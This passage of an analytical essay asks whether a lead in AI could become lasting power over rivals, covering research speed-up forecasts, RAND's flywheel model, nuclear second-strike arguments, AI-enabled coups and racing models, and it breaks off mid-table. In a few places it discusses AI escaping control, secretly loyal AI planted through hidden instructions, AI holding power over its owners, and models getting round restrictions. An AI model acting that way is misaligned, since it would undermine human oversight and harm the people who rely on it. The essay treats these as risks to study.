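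A large gain in one part of research can produce a much smaller gain overall. In July Thomas Kwa, also of METR, analysed Anthropic's report that its code output had risen eightfold. In one of Kwa's scenarios, researchers write code more than 20 times as fast but get only 2.75 times as much research done, because the rest of their work holds them up. Others at METR disagree with his analysis.

If Cotra is right, the sceptics are partly right too, because other limits absorb most of a tenfold gain in labour. On her assumptions, quadrupling the pace would take 49 times the original labour, even before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. A company could perhaps get that much labour from AI, but every additional AI researcher would use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

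Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

A shortage of compute would slow everyone down but might not make the race closer. If the number of experiments developers can run limits progress, the developer with the most chips can learn the most. A shortage would therefore hurt Chinese companies more than American ones.

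### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier after METR's assessment. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had moved them only slightly earlier. By November, all the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

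They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, the leading company might go from automating its research to surpassing experts at virtually everything in months, about the time Chinese developers have typically needed to match a single American model.

The group used several methods, with results ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them start from the same information about Anthropic. For the earliest date, the forecasters took their existing model and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. They derived the 1.7 from METR, taking 80 per cent of a 90 per cent speed-up to get 72 per cent. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4 per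 cent chance. The forecasters were therefore relying on the model's rarest runs just after it had made a bad prediction, and they don't yet know what was wrong with it. Still, extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line also gives a date in 2027.

### Will the results leak?

Even if AI research accelerates as the forecasters expect, the leader holds its advantage only if it can keep its discoveries to itself. Kokotajlo's 2019 argument fails if leaks speed up tenfold or more. AI could speed them up, since a model that is good at research may also be good at hacking, and distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, works better when the model being copied is stronger.

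Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model's weights. But the theft would have to be recent to close the gap. At twice the current pace of progress, a three-month-old recipe would be out of date by a factor of 2.4. The thief would also need enough chips to use it. Leaks therefore seem likely to keep American companies close together, since they all have large data centres, but may help China less.

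### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

A lead could also grow through ordinary business. A country with better AI might use it more widely, learn from that use, earn more money and buy more chips. Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND published a mathematical model of this in February 2026. He calls the possible result a decisive economic advantage, meaning a lead that keeps widening through its own economic effects until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

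Sytsma considers two countries or groups of countries, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can replace any human worker. He tracks three gaps between them:

- Δx is the gap in technology, or how good each side's AI is.
- Δz is the gap in deployment, or how much work each side's AI does across the economy.
- Δh is the gap in the hardware available to run the AI.

The gaps are logarithms, so 0 means that the two sides are level, 0.7 that the leader is ahead twofold, and 4.6 that it is ahead a hundredfold. They change according to these equations:

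yearly change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

yearly change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

yearly change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's initial head start, which lasts from three months to two years and then fades. The other symbols describe how the gaps affect themselves and one another:

| Symbol | Meaning | Range Sytsma tried |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast a technology lead erodes (if negative) or feeds itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
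| λz | How fast a deployment lead erodes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware lead erodes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens its use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

A country can't run more AI than its hardware allows, and it learns only from the AI it runs, so the first equation uses the smaller of Δz and Δh. In the second, τ reduces any deployment beyond what the hardware allows.

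When hardware is plentiful, the gap in income per person is Δy = 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz), where Δκ is the gap in other capital, such as factories. If investors respond quickly, Δκ soon equals Δx + Δz, and so does Δy. Slow investment makes the income gap take longer to open, but it can't stop a technology lead that is already growing.

### When does the flywheel turn?

Suppose that hardware is plentiful and that both technology and deployment leads erode if left alone, so λx and λz are negative. The leader still pulls away if

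βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop from deployment to technology and back, which Sytsma calls a "development flywheel". The right side is the strength of the forces that help the follower catch up.

Following the loop once in Sytsma's flywheel example shows where the condition comes from. In that example, β and ρ are both 0.9, and λx and λz are both −0.2. A technology gap of 1 widens the deployment gap until erosion offsets the growth, at 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. A deployment gap of 4.5 can then support a technology gap of 4.5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or about 20. The technology gap becomes about 20 times its original size because βρ (0.81) is about 20 times λxλz (0.04).

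His "scaling wall" example has weak links and fast erosion, with β at 0.05, ρ at 0.1, and λx and λz both at −0.25. A technology gap of 1 now supports a deployment gap of only 0.4, which supports a technology gap of 0.08. The follower catches up because βρ (0.005) is smaller than λxλz (0.0625).

Nobody knows β or ρ for an AI that can do any job, so Sytsma tried values from 0 to 1 for each. Customers of today's AI companies move to better models, which hints at a high ρ. But OpenAI evidently did not learn enough from its many early users to stay ahead of Anthropic, which hints at a low β.

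If hardware is scarce, a lead can grow through a different loop, in which the leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI on it and learns from the results. With fast investment, the lead grows when βμ > λx(λh + μ). Sytsma's "stable gap" example would easily meet the flywheel condition if hardware were plentiful, since βρ (0.08) is well above λxλz (0.0225). But the left side of the scarce-hardware condition is 0.01 and the right side is 0.015, so the lead slowly shrinks if hardware is scarce.

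AI companies use revenue to buy compute. Todd (2026) finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when he wrote. But a company doesn't need to lead in AI to afford chips, since Google can pay for them from its search business and others can borrow.

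### Four thousand simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from his ranges. He varied the length of the head start and the speed of investment, making eight cases in all. These are the shortest and longest head starts:

| Head start | Investment | Runs in which the gaps close | Runs that reach a hundredfold income gap in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 45.8% |
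| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 58.4% |

In the rest of the runs the lead grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's. To open a hundredfold gap in that time, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

A head start of two years instead of three months makes a hundredfold gap more common, because the lead is larger to begin with, but it hardly affects how often the gaps close. After the head start, the strength of the loops determines whether a lead grows or shrinks.

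The percentages depend on the range of values Sytsma chose for λx, so they aren't probabilities. When λx is positive, a technology lead reinforces itself. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about five-eighths of all runs. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 1,942 reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. Runs with a positive λx therefore made up 96 per cent of those that reached a hundredfold gap.

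So the result depends mostly on how likely one thinks self-reinforcement is. Someone who gives it a 10 per cent chance, and accepts all of Sytsma's other ranges, should put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 per cent, compared with an average of 51 per cent across his simulations.

The upper limit for λx is also questionable. Sytsma derives it from Eth and Davidson's work by supposing that automation makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress counts towards better technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying by the follower:

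0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The 1.4 is the yearly logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency when efficiency doubles every six months. Sytsma rounds the answer down to 0.50. But the calculation gives how much the lead grows each year, while the equation multiplies λx by the existing lead. The two match only when the lead is 2.7-fold. At a tenfold lead, the leader in the model pulls away more than twice as fast as the calculation supports, which probably makes extreme gaps too common.

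Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, some leads that grow forever in his model would level off, though perhaps at a very high level.

### Can a follower intervene late?

Sytsma then took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower intervene once the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards, government purchasing and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

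| Policy | Hundredfold gap avoided, self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gap avoided, other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When technology feeds itself, even strong denial usually fails. It delays the hundredfold gap by 1.3 years on average, because the policies mostly slow deployment and hardware, while the lead grows through research. Starting earlier raises the success rate of strong denial to about 25 per cent. In the other runs, the follower has a much better chance because it can break the loop at several points. These percentages come from only about 80 runs.

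A real follower may not have such powerful tools. America leads in AI and, with its allies, controls most of the supply of advanced chips, so China could hardly keep them from American companies. China could withhold other things data centres need, such as transformers, but America could probably find or build replacements sooner than China could replace the most advanced lithography machines.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

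Davidson has also argued that a country could become dominant simply by growing much faster than everyone else. The argument depends on growth speeding up. If two economies follow the same path, with one a year ahead, the leader is 3 per cent larger when both grow at 3 per cent a year. It is twice as large once both double every year, and ten times as large once both grow tenfold every year, even though the follower is still only a year behind.

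This would explain why industrialising first did not let Britain outgrow everyone else. When economies grow by 2 per cent a year, one with a 50-year lead is still less than three times the size of the other. Transformative AI might make much shorter leads matter more.

America produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. To reach nine-tenths, its economy would have to grow 27-fold relative to all the others combined. At the pace of RAND's hundredfold runs, that would take about 14 years. If America grew at 10 per cent a year, as China did for about three decades, and the rest of the world grew at 3 per cent, it would take 50 years, which would give other countries plenty of time to adopt the same technology.

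Davidson's scenario therefore requires growth far beyond anything in history, and other countries would have to stay behind while it happens. Better software alone would probably not be enough, because an economy can't double every year without building power stations, mines and factories at the same rate. AI could run robots to build them, but existing factories would have to make the first few million robots, and China installs more than eight times as many industrial robots a year as the United States. If physical production limited growth, the country that grew fastest might not be the one that had the best AI first.

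## Could a lead in AI become lasting power over rivals?

A country might also turn a lead in AI into power by force or by credible threats. Any of these routes could lead to what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), but complete world domination is very hard to achieve. The United States didn't achieve it in 1945, when it had the only atomic bombs and by far the largest economy.

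To get from a lead in AI to world domination, five things would have to be true:

1. The leader's AI is far enough ahead of everyone else's.
2. The leader can turn better AI into weapons, wealth or influence.
3. It can do so before its rivals catch up or intervene.
4. It is willing to use the power it has gained.
5. It controls the AI.

A claim with five steps can be doubtful even if each step is likely. If each step has a 70 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is only 17 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 59 per cent. But a very large lead makes the later steps easier, since a leader thirty years ahead needs less time and takes smaller risks. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the lead could get.

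Bostrom left the fourth step out of his definition, so someone could have a decisive advantage and choose not to use it. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* restores that step, because a weapon its owner would never use hardly counts as an advantage. It defines an advantage as decisive if the leader has the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. This definition is easier to apply than Bostrom's, and under it the same technology could be decisive for a terrorist group but not for a democracy unwilling to use it.

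### The Gulf War argument

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case that a lead in AI could bring a decisive military advantage. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft.

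He then imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much cleverer than the best humans, working on weapons day and night. They might make a century of military progress in under a decade. Robot factories would turn the new designs into huge numbers of drones and missile interceptors. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow the work, but he thinks the leader wouldn't need anything godlike to win.

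If military technology advanced a century in a decade, ten times the usual pace, a lead of two or three years would become like the coalition's over Iraq. But America's seven-month lead over China would be worth only about six years. For it to be worth 25, military technology would have to advance more than forty times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months could be decisive if an intelligence explosion took AI from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. The first superintelligent systems might then disable other countries' forces by hacking, before anyone had built new weapons.

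The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than it seems from the casualty figures. The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began. The military analyst Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that better technology kept coalition losses so low only because the Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. Iraq also bought most of its advanced weapons abroad and could not have developed answers to American ones, as China can. The coalition also left Saddam Hussein in power despite its one-sided victory.

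### Getting rich enough to give orders

Weapons are only one of the ways in which AGI could shift power between America and China, according to CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). It lists five:

- faster growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- AI that escapes control on a large scale
- political effects that follow from the rest

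The last two could easily weaken the leader. A country might get AGI first and then spend years in domestic conflict over the jobs lost to it. CNAS also stresses that AGI would bring dominance only if it could perform particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. For example, an AI that can design a better fighter aircraft in a week is not much help to an air force if testing and building the aircraft still take fifteen years.

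Tom Davidson's argument that a fast-growing economy could outgrow all the others belongs under the first heading. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (2025), he himself raises two serious objections to it. One is that countries that trade with each other grow together. If everyone else had similar AI and traded freely, the rest of the world, with three-quarters of world output, could outgrow America, with its quarter. To be sure of outgrowing the rest, a country or group of allies would need more than half of world output, which America and its allies already have.

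The other objection is that the technology would spread. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside America, so American AI companies would make a lot of money by renting their models to, say, German manufacturers. German workers would use the models to learn how to build advanced robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to bar American companies from some of their most profitable sales. Davidson thinks it more likely that America and its allies would work together to outgrow authoritarian countries, by extending their existing controls on chips.

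He also suggests that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming most of the sun's energy while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth. It could then stay dominant after others had caught up in technology. This is very speculative, as Davidson says, and other countries would have good reason to object while they still could.

Even enormous wealth doesn't give a country much control over a nuclear-armed rival. The combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries have not been able to make it give up its bombs. By comparison, the extreme outcome in Sytsma's simulations was a hundredfold gap in income.

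A richer country can weaken a nuclear-armed rival slowly, though. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that the strain of competing with a richer America contributed to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had thousands of nuclear weapons. A country with a lead in AI could also demand a series of small concessions, none of them worth a nuclear war. This would be dangerous because nobody can be sure which demand the other side will treat as one too many. AI that could predict or manipulate foreign leaders would help the country making the demands, but those leaders would probably have their own AI advisers, and would trust them more.

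### What could a perfect general win?

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that even a perfect intelligence would win wars easily. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the university's Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) starts from the fact that armies try to be unpredictable.

Suppose an army can attack through a northern or a southern pass, and the defender has only enough troops to hold one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker will run into those troops half the time, however clever it is. Game theorists call choosing at random like this a mixed strategy. Weisiger's historical example is the German attack through the Ardennes in 1940, which succeeded brilliantly. But if the French and British had realised sooner what was happening, they could have cut off the German army. An AGI might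 have identified Germany's best option, but that option could still have failed.

However, the coin toss protects the defender only if the attacker can't see where the troops are and the troops can hold the pass once they get there. Better sensors could reveal the troops, and better weapons could defeat them even if they guard the right pass. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi troops lost almost wherever they stood. So this part of Weisiger's argument is about the limits of what an AI can do by cleverness alone, but Aschenbrenner is mostly talking about new weapons.

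Weisiger argues that armies adapt to their rivals' new weapons. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. Firepower is so intense that no system survives for long near the front, so an army with AGI would still depend on how fast its factories could replace lost equipment. He adds that AI well short of AGI can provide many of the benefits of speed, so a rival without AGI could have them too. An army that hadn't adopted AI at all would be much worse off.

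How well this works depends on how fast the defender can adapt. Nets are quick to put up, but the most important weapons take many years to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's new class of missile submarine. Construction of the first one began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If technology advanced at ten times the ordinary pace, it would make more than a century's worth of progress while the shipyard built one submarine.

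The leader's shipyards are slow too, so its quickest gains would come from things it doesn't have to build, such as better analysis of the intelligence it already collects or the discovery of flaws in other countries' software. Weisiger agrees that an AGI is most likely to outperform people in cyberspace. But he notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had strong reasons to try, and that militaries can keep their most critical systems off any outside network. An AI would also have blind spots when first used, and a determined enemy would look for them. However, the record of human hackers is only a rough guide to what a superintelligence could do, and the argument about cyberattacks is the part of Weisiger's case that AI progress could most easily overturn.

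### A rival one step behind

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question the usual argument that the first AGI would be decisive. If levels of AI capability are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that argument requires some level N at which AI can dominate anyone with level N − 1. They think it at least as plausible that no single step is enough. Level 30 might dominate level 15, but a rival at level 29 could probably defend itself.

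On this view, the number of levels between the two sides matters most. If each new level takes six months to reach and the follower is six months behind, it is always one level behind. For a seven-month lag to put the follower 15 levels behind, a new level would have to arrive every two weeks. That is far faster than progress so far, but an intelligence explosion might produce it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is an open question.

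A small step in ability can also make a large difference to the result. A plane that is 2 per cent too heavy may not take off. Perhaps an AI at level 20 can find a flaw in a rival's defences that an AI at level 19 always misses. But the follower at level 19 would reach level 20 soon afterwards and could then repair the flaw, so the leader would have a few weeks or months to find it, trust the finding and act on it.

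The follower could also act against the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach the second or third of five security levels, the fifth of which would keep out the best-resourced states. The follower could therefore steal the leader's model, although an old model would not help for long. It could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains why a government might consider bombing a nuclear power's data centres, even though doing so would be reckless. Rivals would fear what the paper calls "trampling", in which the leader uses its advantage to end their existence as independent countries. A government that expected to be trampled might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. Whether it acted in time would depend on how much it knew about the leader's unreleased models.

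### Could AI find every submarine?

Complete domination would also require the leader to neutralize other countries' nuclear weapons. A country deters attack if it has a second-strike capability, meaning it can absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker's cities. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed whether AI could eliminate this capability in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. An attacker could try to destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons at once, block the order to retaliate, or shoot down whatever the country launched.

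The first of these is hard because the attacker must not miss anything, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Russia and China also have missiles on lorries, which they can hide in tunnels or under nets and move at night.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers. An attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 22 per cent chance of destroying all 110. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.99 per cent chance against each one. In practice the outcomes would be linked. A breakthrough that exposed one launcher might expose them all, and a decoy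 that fooled the attacker's AI once might fool it everywhere.

The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation, so a president would have to risk losing several cities by relying on an untested system. The victim's forces might also retaliate without an order. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander what to do if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system intended to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

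AI may help the side that is hiding as much as the side that is looking. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* explains that the RAND researcher Edward Geist expects AI to improve military deception and so act as a "fog of war machine". A Lawfare commentary adds that nuclear weapons are an old and fairly simple technology. The first bombs contained no computing equipment, so they could not be hacked.

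These arguments have persuaded most academic specialists more than they have persuaded governments. Winter-Levy describes a rival view, long reflected in American policy, that losing twenty cities is far worse than losing two. Someone who holds this view might see value in an attack that would probably miss a few enemy weapons, or at least want the enemy to think they do.

### A question of cost

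Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that cost, not physics, has protected nuclear arsenals. Attackers could in principle have built enough satellites, underwater drones and interceptors to counter them, but these were far too expensive. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the side with the missiles can always afford to add more. If only the defender had AI that cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, defence would be cheaper than attack.

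That example assumes a hundredfold fall in cost. Pimpale himself forecasts that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would make the interceptor and the missile cost the same. Even tenfold looks optimistic on his evidence. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and production. He thinks this is possible, since much of the price of a specialised component pays for design and testing.

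The follower's costs would also fall if its AI were nearly as good, and it could spend the savings on more missiles or decoys. It could also use something other than missiles, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing, which could supposedly cross an ocean. Another disadvantage for the leader is that everyone can watch it build interceptors and satellites. Better analysis of existing intelligence would be much harder to notice, and Winter-Levy thinks it could open a "window of vulnerability" that the victim didn't know about.

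The United States had a similar window of advantage from the 1960s to the 1980s, when its navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines. These were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But the navy was probably never good enough to destroy them all, and the Soviet Union had other weapons. Faster AI progress could make such windows wider, but it would not make governments faster at testing a plan or agreeing to carry it out.

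*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes the sensible middle position that nuclear weapons mainly give countries more time. China could use the time well, because it has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has a much larger arsenal but little AI, so its position would get worse as other economies grew. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or pressure. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally would have the least protection. They could lose much of their independence even if no one achieved the complete domination that Bostrom described.

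These claims warrant only modest confidence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the evidence on AI and nuclear stability as in its early stages at best, and notes that different assumptions can support opposite conclusions. The risks of AI might even make leaders more cautious about letting it make decisions.

### Would the leader use it?

Even a government that could disarm its rivals might not want to. America held back during its nuclear monopoly, and President Eisenhower later objected to nuclear war because "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". More accurate weapons could weaken this restraint. Pimpale argues that they would allow much smaller explosions, so an attack could kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. That toll would still be horrifying, and it assumes that the attack works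 and nobody retaliates.

Only some kinds of advantage would let a leader get its way by threats alone. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which the owner can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which stop working once the victim knows about them. A missile shield is public, but a hidden flaw in a rival's command system is covert because the rival will repair it as soon as it hears the threat. A leader whose advantage was mostly covert would have to attack or accept having little to bargain with.

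Winning a war does not guarantee political control. America had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and Afghanistan and failed in both. One reply is that those failures came from the limits of human occupiers, who were few and expensive, did not speak the language and wanted to go home. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of robotic police officers, AI that can check every citizen for disloyalty and an army that never disobeys. These might make both conquering a country and controlling it much easier. Weisiger would answer that people would resist harder if they believed a machine was manipulating them, but their resistance would matter less to a ruler who didn't need their work.

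How large a lead is needed also depends on what the leader cares about. A democracy that values its own cities would want to be nearly certain of success before acting. A dictator might accept the loss of a few million people. An AI that could restore itself from backup copies might accept losses that no human government would, and so could act with a much smaller lead.

### Who would hold the power?

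The US government does not own the leading American AI companies or run their models, yet most writing about the AI race assumes that if an American company builds the most powerful AI, America has it. Segal calls the developers both indispensable partners for states and "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right".

A company would find it hard to turn its lead into rule over others. It depends on courts to enforce its contracts, and the government can cut off its power supply and seize its data centres. If it built its own weapons, it would have to hide them from the state as well as from its competitors. Davidson thinks one company is less likely than one country to be able to outgrow the world economy, though he still finds it "strikingly plausible" that a company could. That would presumably require a government unable or unwilling to tax the company, break it up or take it over.

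A small group inside a company or government might have a better chance, because it could use existing institutions. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers, police and officials, and some of them can refuse an order. AI that did their jobs could remove that check. It might be openly loyal to one person, or secretly loyal through a hidden instruction that the army using it had not discovered. A few people might also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

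This changes how much a country's citizens would gain from its lead. Americans who support a race because they fear Chinese dictatorship assume that the American winner would answer to American voters. But the same AI that could disarm China could also help a president or a chief executive ignore Congress. Davidson also argues that a democratic America would find it hard to cut off trade with friendly countries in order to outgrow them, whereas a group that had seized power could order it.

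Finally, the AI itself might hold the power. People who expect the first superintelligence to make its owner dominant assume that its operators can keep it under control, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* observes. Those who reject that assumption often agree with the rest of the argument, including the speed of progress and the scale of the advantage. They think the AI would hold that advantage over everyone, including its owner, so a larger advantage would be worse.

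The leader would also have to keep control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the first AGI might behave well but a more powerful successor might not. Even if every system did as its users intended, competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions, until nobody could take them back. A government might then win the race, keep its AI obedient for years and still end up making few decisions itself.

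### What evidence would change the odds?

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gap** | One developer or country stays ahead by a growing margin, including on private tests | Followers keep matching each new model within months |
| **Conversion into power** | AI greatly shortens the time between a design and a weapon in service, or lets one economy grow several times faster than others | New designs still wait years for testing, parts and factories |
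| **Time** | Developers keep their best models secret for long periods and prevent theft | Rivals steal or copy advances quickly, and adapt their nuclear forces faster than the leader can threaten them |
| **Will** | The leader prepares to disarm a rival, or makes large demands backed by threats | The leader accepts limits on itself that others can check |
| **Control** | Developers can predict how a new model will behave, and outside tests bear them out | Models keep getting round restrictions in ways that surprise their developers |

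On the first step, the evidence in late 2026 is mostly against a decisive lead. Followers keep catching up within months, and even Anthropic's faster research has not yet widened its lead in released models. Sytsma recommends watching how fast countries deploy AI, how much they invest in hardware and how much they learn from use, because a lead could start to reinforce itself before any single model looked like a dramatic advance.

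Other countries should be able to see the second step happening, because no country could fill the oceans with sensors, launch tens of thousands of interceptors or double its economy every year in secret. Weisiger's argument will look much weaker if AI-designed weapons start entering service in two years instead of fifteen, and Aschenbrenner's will look much weaker if AI designs pile up while factories struggle to build them.

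The remaining steps are harder to observe. A government that had found a hidden weakness in a rival's nuclear forces would keep it secret, and an AI system with a secret loyalty would look like any other until someone made use of that loyalty. The lack of public evidence is therefore only weakly reassuring, and may not reassure a rival government with a lot to lose.

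## If being first matters, is it wise to race?

Even if the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, racing to be first might not be wise. Going faster usually means taking less care, and it gives rivals a reason to hurry too. A country could improve its chance of winning and still end up worse off, because the superintelligence it built would be more likely to go wrong.

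### Trading safety for speed

The best-known model of this problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and decides how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care takes time, so the team with the highest skill minus care finishes first. If the winner's care is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, there is a disaster and everyone gets nothing.

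A team that wins safely gets 1. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1 they think losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's skill, and the leader is ahead of the second-best team by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses care *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own care to just under *s* − Δ, which is then roughly the payoff it can expect. By staying behind, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore overtake if

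*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*

So the leader can't afford to be more careful than Δ/*e*. This is the chance of disaster that results:

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | *e* = 0.25 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

(An advantage of 1 would equal all the speed a team could gain by dropping every precaution.)

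Extra teams make disaster more likely, because the top two are then likely to be closer in skill. If skill varies at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. When *e* is 1, this raises the average chance of disaster from 67 per cent to 83 per cent. Knowing the teams' skills also makes disaster more likely. If neither of two teams knew anybody's skill, even its own, the chance would be only 50 per cent. A team that knows it is slightly behind can cut just enough care to win, whereas one that doesn't know has to guess how much to cut.

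The model leaves a lot out. It assumes that care only slows a team down, whereas real customers may avoid an AI that misbehaves. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, add that the model doesn't explain why anyone chooses to invest in the race. Still, the model suggests a problem with trying to make AI safer by widening a lead. With *e* at 0.5, raising the leader's advantage from 0.25 to 0.5 removes the danger. But if the leader's methods frighten the other team enough to raise *e* to 1, the chance of disaster returns to 50 per cent.

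### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND consider two countries that each choose between a careful AI programme and a fast one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by going fast whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both were careful. In a trust dilemma, which they call a coordination game, each country prefers to be careful as long as the other is.

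In the model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. That country gets a payoff of *A*, and the other, which can still use the technology, gets *B*. Each country chooses either to be careful or to go fast. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one is careful, its chance of being first is *x*, which is less than half. If either goes fast, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe.

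Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. These numbers are invented. With a cost of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma (country 1's payoff comes first in each pair):

| | Country 2 careful | Country 2 fast |
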